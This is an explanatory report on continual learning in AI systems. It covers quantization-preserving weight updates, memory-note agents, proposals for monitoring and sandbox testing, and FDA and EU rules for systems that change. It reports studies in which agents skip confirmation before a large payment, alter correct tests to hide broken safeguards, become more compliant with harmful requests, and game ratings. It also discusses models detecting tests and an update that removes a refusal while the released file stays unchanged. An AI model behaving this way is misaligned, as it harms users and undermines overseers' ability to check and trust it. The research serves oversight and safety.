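In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said continual learning at scale was fairly distant for the most advanced models. In May, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote that changing the weights of general-purpose language models after deployment was still under research. Companies don't always disclose how their products learn, so smaller or private uses may exist.

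Midbrain, a company that sells memory for AI agents, has looked into moving that memory into weights. Its product currently adds notes about a user to the text of each request. Derehag (2026) tested the idea for the company in *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, using a second network to convert documents into adapters while the main model's weights stayed frozen. With an adapter for a single document, the model scored 0.755 on a measure of answer accuracy, compared with 0.882 when it could read the text. Many of its mistakes were correct answers to a different question about the same passage. Adding adapters for unrelated documents made it much less accurate.

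On a test of users' preferences, converting all of a user's long-term notes together was about as accurate as leaving them as text (39.1% against 39.0%). But the system still needed other memories as text, and the savings were modest. Derehag concludes that the practical case for replacing text is limited.

### An update that leaves the released file unchanged

Developers often compress a language model by storing each weight in four bits. This rounds the weight to the nearest of at most 16 values, which depend on a scale shared by a small block of weights. The preprint *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to store new knowledge in the gaps between these values. Its updates change the weights in use but never change the values they round to, so the released file stays the same bit for bit.

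Consider one weight with a stored value of 0.20, where the neighbouring values are 0.10 and 0.40. The halfway points are 0.15 and 0.30, and anything between them rounds to 0.20. Liu and colleagues leave a margin of 1% of this width at each end, which gives a range of 0.1515 to 0.2985. They call this range the weight's cell. The invariant set contains every combination of weights in which each one is inside its own cell:

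C = C_1 × C_2 × … × C_N

The set is a rectangle for two weights and a box with billions of dimensions for billions of weights. Rounding any point in the box with the original scales gives back the released file. The scales have to stay fixed because each depends on the largest weight in its block, so recalculating them after moving that weight could change the codes of the other weights in the block.

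To keep the weights inside the box, Liu and colleagues train a different number, z, and calculate each weight from it:

w = ŵ + M tanh(z)

The stored value ŵ is 0.20, and M is the distance to the nearer end of the cell, 0.0485. The function tanh stays between −1 and 1. If training sets z to 1, the weight becomes 0.237, and even if training goes badly wrong and sets z to 100, the weight only reaches about 0.2485. The proof that the file stays the same therefore doesn't depend on the data or the learning rate. In the full method, two small tables of numbers determine z for every weight, and these tables form a separate update file that an engineer can remove.

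The proof assumes that the computer stores the weights precisely enough, and the researchers check the result by rounding every weight again. In each of two long series of updates, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth update, and the check caught it both times.

### Do earlier tests still hold?

The network's answers depend on both the file and the update, so its behaviour can change even when the file doesn't. Suppose one unit adds up 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1 and with a weight of 0.20, giving an output of 200. If an update raises every weight to 0.24, the weights still round to 0.20, but the output rises to 240. If the next layer triggers a refusal only when this output is below 220, the update removes the refusal without changing the file.

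Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the updated model a different function and don't claim that the original tests apply to it. The method is meant to change what the model does, and their updates taught models between 83% and 99% of a set of real facts. The updates also had side effects, and in one series the first update alone lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by 8.2 points while the file stayed the same.

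A worse case came from an older technique, which trains without restricting the weights and then moves each one to the nearest point in its cell. One such training run became unstable. The correction put every weight back inside its cell, so the model would have passed the file check, but it was useless. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, was 2.1 million, compared with 11 or 29 for the released model, depending on the text.

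By contrast, moving the weights in random directions by up to a quarter of the available room raised perplexity only from 11.34 to 11.39. How far the weights move therefore matters less than whether they move together in a harmful direction, which is another difficulty with bounding updates. Liu and colleagues tried to predict the change in a model's outputs from the size of the cells, but their formula underestimated it by a factor of 16 for small random movements and 383 for the largest. NASA's floating limiter avoided this problem by restricting the commands the network sent to the aircraft instead of the network's weights.

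The unchanged file is still useful because engineers can always remove the update and return to exactly the model they tested earlier. They can also remove the update to find out whether it caused a fault. But the updated model needs its own tests, as any new checkpoint would.

The method also runs out of room, because each update starts where the last one finished, usually closer to the nearest edge of the cell. Eventually the model can hardly learn, although the file still passes every check. Engineers can restore the room by rounding the weights again and issuing a new file, which changed between 1% and 35% of the codes in the experiments. One experiment put a model with eight billion weights through six updates, with a new file after every second update and some replay of old material. The model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier task, but its recall of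 newly added material fell from 76% for the first task to 38% for the last.

### Testing where the learning leads

If every copy of a model learns separately, nobody can run a full set of tests after each update. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying how the learning process behaves over many possible histories and using the results to predict what individual copies will do. They describe each copy by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do), because the weights are too numerous to compare directly.

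The first part of their proposal is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which copies of a system learn over many sessions. For example, a company could run 1,000 copies of a tutoring model, each with a different simulated pupil. Every ten sessions, the company would pause the learning and test whether each copy still explains problems or has started doing the pupils' homework. Evaluators could write some of the sessions, let simulated pupils react to the tutor in others, and have attackers try to steer the tutor. If a system chooses its own tasks, it should be able to do so in the sandbox too. A system that can detect the sandbox might behave differently there.

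These runs show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often it develops them. They also provide training data for the second part, a monitor that predicts how a copy in real use will change. Each training example pairs a copy's state and its next few sessions with the test results that followed. The monitor might estimate a 15% chance that a particular tutor will be doing the student's homework after 20 more sessions, which would give the company time to intervene. It should also warn people when its predictions are becoming unreliable.

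Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that two obstacles could prevent this. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow rapidly, as they do in the weather. If two tutors differ by 0.001 on some measure of behaviour and the difference doubles every session, it will be about 1 after ten sessions. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only three or four sessions.

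The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. A single sandbox run can reveal a harmful pattern, but no number of runs can rule one out, because every copy might settle into a harmless pattern while an unusual history would lead to a harmful one. Even if the simulated pupils were perfectly realistic and none of 1,000 simulated tutors went wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence, or 3,000 out of a million users. Real users may also include people trying to corrupt the tutor, who wouldn't behave like typical pupils.

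They suggest designing systems to avoid these obstacles. For instance, a contractive update rule brings copies closer together when they have the same experiences. If a weight moves halfway to 1 in each session, copies that start at 0 and 0.8 reach 0.5 and 0.9 after one session, and 0.75 and 0.95 after two. This makes the outcome easier to predict, but the copies would converge just as reliably on something harmful if their experiences led to it. Developers could also limit how much a copy learns before a new evaluation, or have learning stop automatically when the monitor's confidence drops.

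The proposal is reasonable but largely untested. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite only one working monitor, built by another team, and it predicts how a language model's behaviour changes within a conversation while its weights stay fixed. Starting with today's systems, as they recommend, would show how common chaos and multiple attractors are.

### When tests become training data

To illustrate the need for repeated tests, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users. When it refuses a request, some users reply that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from users' satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less often, even if no one attacks it.

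Continual testing creates another problem, because the assistant may learn from the tests. It could become more careful when a request resembles a safety test and stay careless otherwise. Chan raises the same concern, especially for systems that treat every reaction as feedback. Engineers could reduce the risk by pausing learning during tests, as in Pacchiardi and colleagues' sandbox, or by testing a separate copy. Chan also points out that the reinforcement learning that makes a model behave well costs too much to repeat after every update.

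Chan looks for checks that take few resources and might still work after the network changes. One is metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other instead of comparing them with an answer key. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws change in 2030. But a car that ignores red lights at all hours would also pass this test. Chan says that researchers haven't yet applied such checks to continual learning and that the checks probably won't be enough.

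Chan and the Oxford Initiative both want to separate the parts of a network that learn from the parts that should stay the same. She compares this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's web of beliefs, in which new experience mostly changes the beliefs at the edge and rarely those at the centre. Engineers would need to know which weights hold the central beliefs. The Oxford Initiative also wants "differential interpretability", meaning tools that can detect whether a particular safety feature has survived the last million updates. The model-diffing experiments are a start, but none followed a feature through nearly that many updates.

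### Could learning change a model's values?

A 2026 forum post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, argues that a model's goals could change after release and describes three ways this might happen. The simplest is that developers choose the training data before release but not the situations a model learns from afterwards. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and a model that learns on the job might respond to its incentives similarly. The post cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it.

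A model might also revise its values by thinking about them. If it has learned to be both helpful and honest, and the two conflict, it might decide that one always comes first. A chatbot with fixed weights loses this conclusion when the conversation ends, but a model that keeps learning could store it and apply it everywhere. The post calls this process value systematization and accepts that it can be desirable, as it sometimes is when people think carefully about ethics. The process could also lead a model to a simple principle with terrible consequences. The third possibility is that goals spread between copies of a model that share memories or weight updates.

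The first of these has the strongest evidence. OpenAI's reward for a playful personality also changed answers outside that personality, and Chan cites research showing that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. The argument about reflection is more speculative, and according to the post, other researchers disagree about whether models would examine their own goals in this way. The existing examples of goals spreading are indirect, such as chatbots persuading people to post prompts that recreate a certain personality elsewhere.

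The post also explains how two safeguards weaken when a model keeps learning after its safety training. Developers may remove dangerous information from the training data before release, but a user could later teach it to the model one harmless-looking piece at a time. Although developers can test a new model in thousands of situations, they can't easily reproduce what it will have learned after months of work.

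All these risks are greater if nobody can read the updates and they can take a model arbitrarily far from the tested version. According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to release such models to the public, although competition could push them to, and they may instead keep the models for internal research and release tested snapshots. The post leaves open whether internal or public use would pose the main danger.

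It is also cautiously optimistic about character training, which aims to give a model stable values and a consistent personality. If that training is robust enough, later learning and reflection may never override it, and a developer could add a little more every day before returning the model to service. The evidence from current models is mixed. Chan mentions that someone turned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, back into something like a plain text predictor by training it on a small collection of web pages. This was a deliberate attempt to remove the assistant's character, and ordinary use might weaken that character much less, but it shows that a modest amount of training can undo character training.

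Continual learning might also help with alignment. Developers could correct a bad habit soon after noticing it, which should be more reliable than adding an instruction to the prompt, as OpenAI did with the goblins. A model that remembers its past actions could explain them more fully, if it is honest. People could also monitor its stored memories, particularly if they are written in ordinary language. The post presents the first benefit, quick correction, as less certain, because a method that teaches a model new skills quickly may not work as well for teaching it better values.

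## Agents that learn by writing notes instead of changing weights

An agent (a language model that can use tools such as a search function or a database) can also learn while its weights stay frozen. After each task it writes down what it has learned, and before a later task it reads the relevant notes. This is in some ways easier to supervise than a network that changes its own weights, because the tested weights stay in place and people can read the notes. However, several experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that agents became less safe after collecting notes that looked harmless.

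### A banking agent that writes rules

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this kind of learning on simulated customer service for a bank. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system in the experiment. The 97 tasks come from τ-bench, a public benchmark. Another language model plays the customer, and the agent succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. The agent has to search about 700 policy documents to find the bank's rules.

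The agent started with an empty memory, went through the full set of tasks four times, and wrote notes after each conversation. With "experience" feedback, it learned only whether it had succeeded. With "instruction" feedback, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. A baseline agent searched the same policy documents but kept no notes.

Each lesson had the form "WHEN this situation, THEN this action". In an invented example, a customer loses her card abroad and the agent orders a replacement to her home address. The correction shows that it should have frozen the card first and sent the new one to her hotel. The agent might then write this rule: "WHEN a customer loses a card while travelling and won't be home soon, THEN freeze the card and send the replacement to the temporary address." In the next round, another customer has left his card in a taxi in Lisbon. The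 agent searches its notes for lost cards, finds the rule, freezes the card and asks where he is staying. Without the note, the agent would probably have repeated the mistake, because its weights had not changed.

If the agent failed and received no correction, it could write only a warning about what to avoid, since it didn't know the right answer. The number of tasks solved, out of 97, changed as follows:

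| Model | Feedback | First round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None (baseline) | 6 | 7 |
| Mistral Large | Right or wrong | 5 | 14 |
| Mistral Large | Correction after failure | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None (baseline) | 22 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Correction after failure | 26 | 48 |

When it learned from corrections, however, Mistral never solved three of the 13 tasks that it solved at least once without notes. Sonnet also lost six of 40, including one that it solved in three of four attempts without notes. A misleading note could explain that last failure, but so could chance. Tablan and colleagues consider Mistral's losses no larger than chance would produce.

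The gains are large, but each condition ran only once, and the feedback was always correct. Real customers would sometimes give wrong feedback. The lessons also seem to have helped mainly when the same problem came up again. Late in the first round, the agent already had notes from most of the other tasks, yet its first-round scores were close to the baseline's.

### What a supervisor can do with a note

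If the rule about lost cards is wrong, a supervisor can find it with a text search and delete it. They can also run the same request with and without the rule to see what difference it makes. In-Cell Learning's removable update files allow a similar comparison, but only for a whole update, which may contain hundreds of facts.

The Memory Company's system merges duplicate notes and writes new ones by generalising from groups of old ones, so a mistake could survive in a general rule after someone deletes the note it came from. In the experiment, no person reviewed these changes.

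### Harmless notes and unsafe actions

Reading an agent's notes is useful only if the reader can tell what they will make the agent do. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it not to keep asking. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one that began "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A supervisor might well approve this note because it is close to what the user said.

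The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions with high-stakes tasks, where checking first would have revealed a problem. With a note of this kind, one agent sent a simulated $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. On 100 everyday tasks outside coding, the agents acted without asking the user this often:

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | The agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
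| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the original conversation H justifies a lesson, and sc(m) the situations that the note m covers. In the first case, the note is too broad:

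sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

This means the note covers at least one situation that the conversation doesn't justify. For example, the user waives confirmation for one old file, but the agent records a waiver for all actions. A supervisor can catch this by comparing the note with the conversation. In the second case, the agent applies a lesson to a situation outside sc(m), so the supervisor will find nothing wrong with the note.

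Both cases occurred. A language model acting as judge rated 93% of the notes as broader than the user's instruction. But notes with the narrower ratings still led to unsafe actions in 79% of episodes, compared with 86% for the broadest. A supervisor who deleted only the broad ones would therefore have left most of the risk. The transcripts contained the full context but still caused harm, though usually less.

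Another of their experiments is closer to the banking study, because the agents learned a procedure from their work. The agents first repaired ten outdated software tests, correctly, and wrote notes such as "when a test disagrees, update the test". They then received 50 programs in which the test was correct and a safeguard was broken. In 82% of attempts with its notes and 3% without them, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault. In one case, agents rewrote a test so that it passed when a user with an unknown role could delete things.

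The researchers designed these tasks to provoke failures and used mostly one family of models, so the percentages don't predict how often this happens in ordinary use. Fable 5's rate of hiding faults rose only from 0% to 5%, which suggests that a model can learn to respect the limits of a note, although a safety filter ended many of its sessions early.

### When notes accumulate

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens as an agent collects more notes. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, they let agents gather experience from harmless web tasks and then gave them harmful requests. All seven models became more likely to comply. GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17% to 23%.

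A longer prompt can distract a model regardless of its content, so the researchers also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o complied with 37% of harmful requests without notes, 51% with them, and 38% with the extra instructions. The content of the notes therefore caused the increase. Zhao and colleagues explain that the notes describe how to complete tasks but never when to refuse them. Giving the agent more notes at a time made it less safe, although each note was harmless. Notes about refusing harmful requests reduced the problem but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

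Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger drop in a coding agent, which refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first but only 54.4% after three rounds of collecting strategies from ordinary programming problems. In a separate customer service simulation, the agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. The researchers tested it with only ten requests every ten rounds, so the timing is approximate, but a supervisor who checked such an agent monthly could easily miss the change.

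Failures can increase for reasons other than memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on messages sent at Enron, the American energy company, from the period before its collapse. Failures accumulated with and without memory, partly because the emails became more sensitive. The researchers therefore saved copies of the memory at different sizes and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests. They counted a failure only if the agent behaved safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item.

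The failure rate generally rose as memory grew. In simulated medical and university offices, it reached roughly 30% to 50% for systems that searched their whole history, but stayed around 10% to 20% for a system that mostly used recent messages. The researchers chose requests likely to cause failures, so everyday rates would be lower.

Accurate records can combine into a false statement. In one example, two emails gave the severance pay of two employees as £15,000 and £25,000. A person could have checked both emails without finding a mistake. But the memory system summarised the two figures as a range for European staff, and when a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

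They also tested agents that control a user's computer and keep notes in plain text files. Each test included a note about a routine task that would expose passwords or similar secrets if the agent followed the note carelessly. The only change the researchers made was to add unrelated, harmless notes, up to 20,000 tokens of them. Secrets then leaked more often in all seven combinations of model and software, though the exact rates are uncertain because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

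### Reading and filtering a growing store

The banking agent held 388 conversations in each condition and had to write a rule after each one. A person could read 400 short rules in an afternoon. But if the agent uses three at a time, 400 rules allow about 10.6 million combinations, too many for anyone to consider. At a company with 10,000 conversations a day, checking each rule once, at 20 seconds per rule, would take more than 55 hours of reading a day.

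Software can do some of this work. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks a request and the notes retrieved for it before the agent answers. It caught 97% of memory-related failures in the medical office and 98% in the university, but judging by its other scores, about half of its alarms were false. The company could have the agent answer without the notes whenever there is an alarm, so a false alarm would do fairly little harm.

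Instructing the agent helps less. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger remedy against deliberately misleading memories. One Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 77% of questions in the first round. Safety instructions reduced this to 49%, and adding a tool for correcting memories reduced it to 20%. On tasks where the misleading memories described a sequence of actions, the instructions only reduced the rate from 77% to 75%, and adding the tool reduced it to 70%. Correcting a false statement about medicine seems easier than noticing that a familiar procedure leaves out a check.

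When agents share notes, both good and bad lessons can reach more of them. In the banking study, Mistral's average success rate rose from 6% to 29% when it used Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet's rose from 25% to 31% with Mistral's. But Sonnet also failed all four attempts at one task that it had solved three times out of four by itself. Tablan and colleagues cite earlier work in which one model's notes made another perform worse than it did with no memory. Their feedback contained no errors, so they didn't test how a wrong lesson spreads, but any agent connected to a shared store could retrieve one.

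An agent's notes can't override a limit enforced outside the model, such as ordinary code that blocks every large payment until a person approves it.

### Memory stored as numbers

An agent with frozen weights can also carry its memory forward as a list of numbers. Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, studied this with a simple prediction game. In each round, several "experts" predict yes or no, the network makes its own prediction, and then it learns the answer. A good strategy is to trust experts more if they have often been right. The researchers showed mathematically how a network could store this trust in a single vector:

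z = Σ λ_i u_i

Here u_i is a direction that represents expert i, and λ_i is the logarithm of that expert's weight in the vote. Each correct prediction adds a constant, η, to λ_i. Suppose η is 0.5, and expert A has been right eight times and expert B four times. Then λ is 4 for A and 2 for B. If A now predicts yes and B predicts no, the strategy gives yes a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), or 88%.

A written note could record "A: 8 correct, B: 4 correct", but a trained network may spread the same information across many numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning. The researchers trained a small network on games with four experts, without telling it what to store, and then fitted a linear probe to its memory. The probe recovered each expert's running total of mistakes almost perfectly (an R² of 1.00, meaning that it explained nearly all the variation). In a second experiment, a probe recovered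 a network's estimates of how much reward different actions would bring.

This is encouraging for oversight, but the researchers knew which quantities to look for and had the correct values to train the probes on. A supervisor of a customer-service agent wouldn't have a list of everything the agent might have learned. Anand and colleagues themselves warn that such memories may be harder to monitor than text.

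### What an agent gives up by learning in text

In the prediction game, the network with numerical memory made 21 fewer mistakes than the best single expert over 1,000 rounds. An otherwise identical network, which could pass only one vocabulary token from each round to the next, made 146 more. This comparison exaggerates the disadvantage of text, because a normal note can contain many words. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, made far fewer mistakes when it could write a short note after each round, and its notes recorded how often each expert had been right. It still did worse than the small network, which had been trained specifically for this game. Its notes also grew longer with more experts. The mathematical design always uses one vector, but that vector needs more numbers as experts are added.

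Storing facts as text instead of in weights may lose very little, since Derehag's model answered more accurately from a document's text than from an adapter. Skills are harder to put into notes. Without memory, Mistral never solved 84 of the banking tasks. It still failed 62 of those in every round after receiving the correct actions for each failure and writing them down.

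## Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators usually approve a product in its current form and expect it to stay that way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at a single point in time, and the maker generally has to apply again before changing it significantly. A network that improves with new data fits this system badly, because every retraining could require another application.

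The US and the EU both let makers get future changes approved in advance. This works best for a device with one narrow job. Neither has a comparable arrangement for general-purpose language models, whose makers can't list everything users might teach the models.

### Approving a change before anyone makes it

The FDA first proposed approving planned changes in advance in a discussion paper in April 2019. In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets device makers change a product without a new application if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has already approved. The FDA published draft guidance in 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that the final version differed little from the draft, except that its title covers all AI, not only machine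 learning. The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise that edition, in which the FDA still asks for a plan in three parts.

Under the December 2024 text, the **description of modifications** lists the specific changes the maker intends to make, such as retraining the network on data from more patients, accepting images from another brand of scanner, or supporting a group of patients for whom the maker previously had too little data. The FDA recommends keeping the list short, and the changes must not alter the device's intended use.

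The **modification protocol** describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the network, test it and release the result. The maker sets the passing scores in advance and keeps the test patients' data away from the developers. It compares each new version with both the most recent version and the original device, because small losses in every update can go unnoticed if each version is compared only with the one before it, as could happen with Cursor's frequent releases. If a new version fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker has to record the failure and not release the version.

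In the **impact assessment**, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the changes affect one another, and estimates their combined effect.

The guidance isn't legally binding, but makers must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application, and the FDA can seize devices whose makers depart from their plans.

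### An ability that nobody planned

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a monitor sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) within a set margin of the original. If the retrained monitor passes the planned tests, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again.

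In another version of the example, retraining leaves both scores unchanged, but the maker notices that the network can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this ability, the maker would need a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing such predictions.

This is a sensible outcome, but it depends on somebody noticing the new ability. The planned tests measured false alarms and sensitivity, and the new network scored the same as the old one on both, so a maker that ran only those tests would have missed the ability.

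The guidance also covers devices whose software updates them automatically, a process the FDA calls continuous learning. The plan has to state how often these updates will happen and whether all devices will change together or each hospital's device will adapt separately. The FDA suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" on automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before applying.

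There is no clear public example of an authorised device that updates itself without a person's approval. Such a device may exist, since public summaries of update plans vary in detail. The FDA has said only that it will consider plans for automatic updates and that these updates add complexity.

### How one device changed under its plan

Fibresolve, made by the US company Imvaria, analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, lung scarring with no known cause. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes its output as additional information for doctors, not a diagnosis on its own. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also considers the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can blow out after a deep breath). If any of these are missing, the device uses version 1.

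Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, describe how Imvaria tested this change. Several of them work for the company. The new version had to identify more than 30% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 80% of patients without it (its specificity). It also had to pass a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new version isn't worse than the old one by more than a set margin:

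lower limit of the 95% interval for (new score − old score) > −10 percentage points

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. To calculate the interval, they drew random samples from these patients 3,000 times and recorded how much the difference varied. The results were:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
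| Other patients correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both lower limits are above −10, so version 2 passed. This is good evidence that it isn't much worse on these patients, but weak evidence that it's better. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time.

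The margin is also generous. If version 2 had missed three more patients than version 1, rather than three fewer, the sensitivity interval would have run from −9.1 to +1.2 and the update would still have passed.

Imvaria had already used the same 300 patients to test version 1, so the comparison doesn't show how version 2 would do at other hospitals. Also, if a company tries 20 candidate updates on the same patients and keeps the best, that update may have scored highest by luck. The FDA therefore asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this kind of bias.

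The test also shows little about what the new network learned. Imvaria could satisfy its plan without knowing which of the new inputs (age, sex and lung capacity) had helped. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that measuring their separate effects would require versions outside the plan's current scope.

Version 2 of Fibresolve didn't learn from use, because it trained on the same earlier patients as version 1. Learning from the patients it was used on would be slow, since the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis in the test group was 213 days. Cursor usually got a programmer's reaction within an hour.

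It isn't entirely clear when the FDA approved the plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that it was part of the device's original authorisation, which dates from 2024. The FDA's database lists a separate clearance for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)" on 7 November 2025 (PCCP is the abbreviation for these plans). The FDA's letter confirms that the agency reviewed a plan as part of that decision. Makers can revise their plans, so both accounts may be correct.

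### Few devices have a plan

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the latest available count, from a research letter by Dabek and colleagues. Of the 794 AI devices they identified that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43, or 5.4%, had a plan. The FDA approved the first plan in the third quarter of 2023. For 28% of the plans, the researchers couldn't find all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

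Dabek and colleagues call the low number a missed opportunity and suspect that unidentified barriers are responsible. Makers may also see little need for a plan if they don't expect to change the device much. The devices are narrower than chatbots. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 devices, and none of those authorised by September 2026 used generative AI or a large language model.

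### The EU's rules for systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in certain products, though aircraft have their own rules. Most recommenders and coding models, which change far more often than medical devices, aren't in this category.

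The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments that took effect in July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the requirements of the EU AI Act. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if the system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

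This resembles the FDA's approach but leaves more undefined. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the description needs. A recruitment company might promise that accuracy will stay between 85% and 95% after each monthly retraining, or it might write only that the system will adapt to new applicants. A supervisor could check the system against the first statement, but the second would permit almost any change.

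The FDA reviews every plan for changes before approving it. Under the EU AI Act, providers of most of the listed high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and credit, carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so a system may go on sale without anyone outside the company having read the planned changes.

For medical devices, separate EU rules can also require a new assessment after a significant change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that the cost and paperwork often lead makers to sell devices with frozen models. The reform would add plans like the FDA's to those rules, but makers of innovative systems often can't anticipate the changes they will want.

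Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take measures against any loops that remain. For example, a bank's network may wrongly reject applicants from a certain trade. The bank never finds out whether they would have repaid, so the network gets no data that would correct the mistake. The bank could approve a small random sample of rejected applicants, much as Pinterest showed some images at random, but bad loans would do more harm than unwanted images. The bank could lose money, and some borrowers might take on debts they can't repay.

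Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data about the system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still meets the requirements. The organisations that use the system may supply some of this data. If a system learns separately at each customer's site, an average across all sites could hide a failure at one of them.

### Can a person understand a system that keeps changing?

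Under Article 14, a provider has to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it's in use. The overseer must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Changing weights affect some of them much more than others:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Effect of changing weights |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and notice faults | What the overseer learned about an earlier version may be wrong |
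| Stay aware of the human tendency to rely too much on automated outputs | A good record in the past is a weaker reason for trust |
| Interpret the output correctly | The same score may come to mean something different |
| Ignore, override or reverse an output | None, if a person has the final decision |
| Stop the system safely | None, if the stop control is outside the network |

Suppose a recruiter learns in March that a network underrates people who took time off to raise children. By June, it may have stopped doing this and begun to underrate people with foreign degrees. The recruiter can still overrule the network or switch it off, but may overrule it in the wrong cases.

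The Act's duty concerns what the system can and can't do. It doesn't require the recruiter to understand the network's weights or internal features, which would be just as hard to read in a frozen network. A provider could probably meet the duty for a slowly changing system by testing each version, keeping its behaviour within a narrow range and giving the overseer a short account of what changed. If the network updated every few minutes, nobody could read those accounts in time, and the overseer would have to rely on the range being right. That is reasonable only if the provider has tested behaviour at the edges of the range and enforces the limits outside the network.

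Article 14 also mentions available interpretation tools, but only as an example of what might help the overseer interpret an output. Model diffing can't yet reliably identify everything a network learned from an update, so a rule requiring a full account of what was learned would probably keep systems that keep learning off the market.

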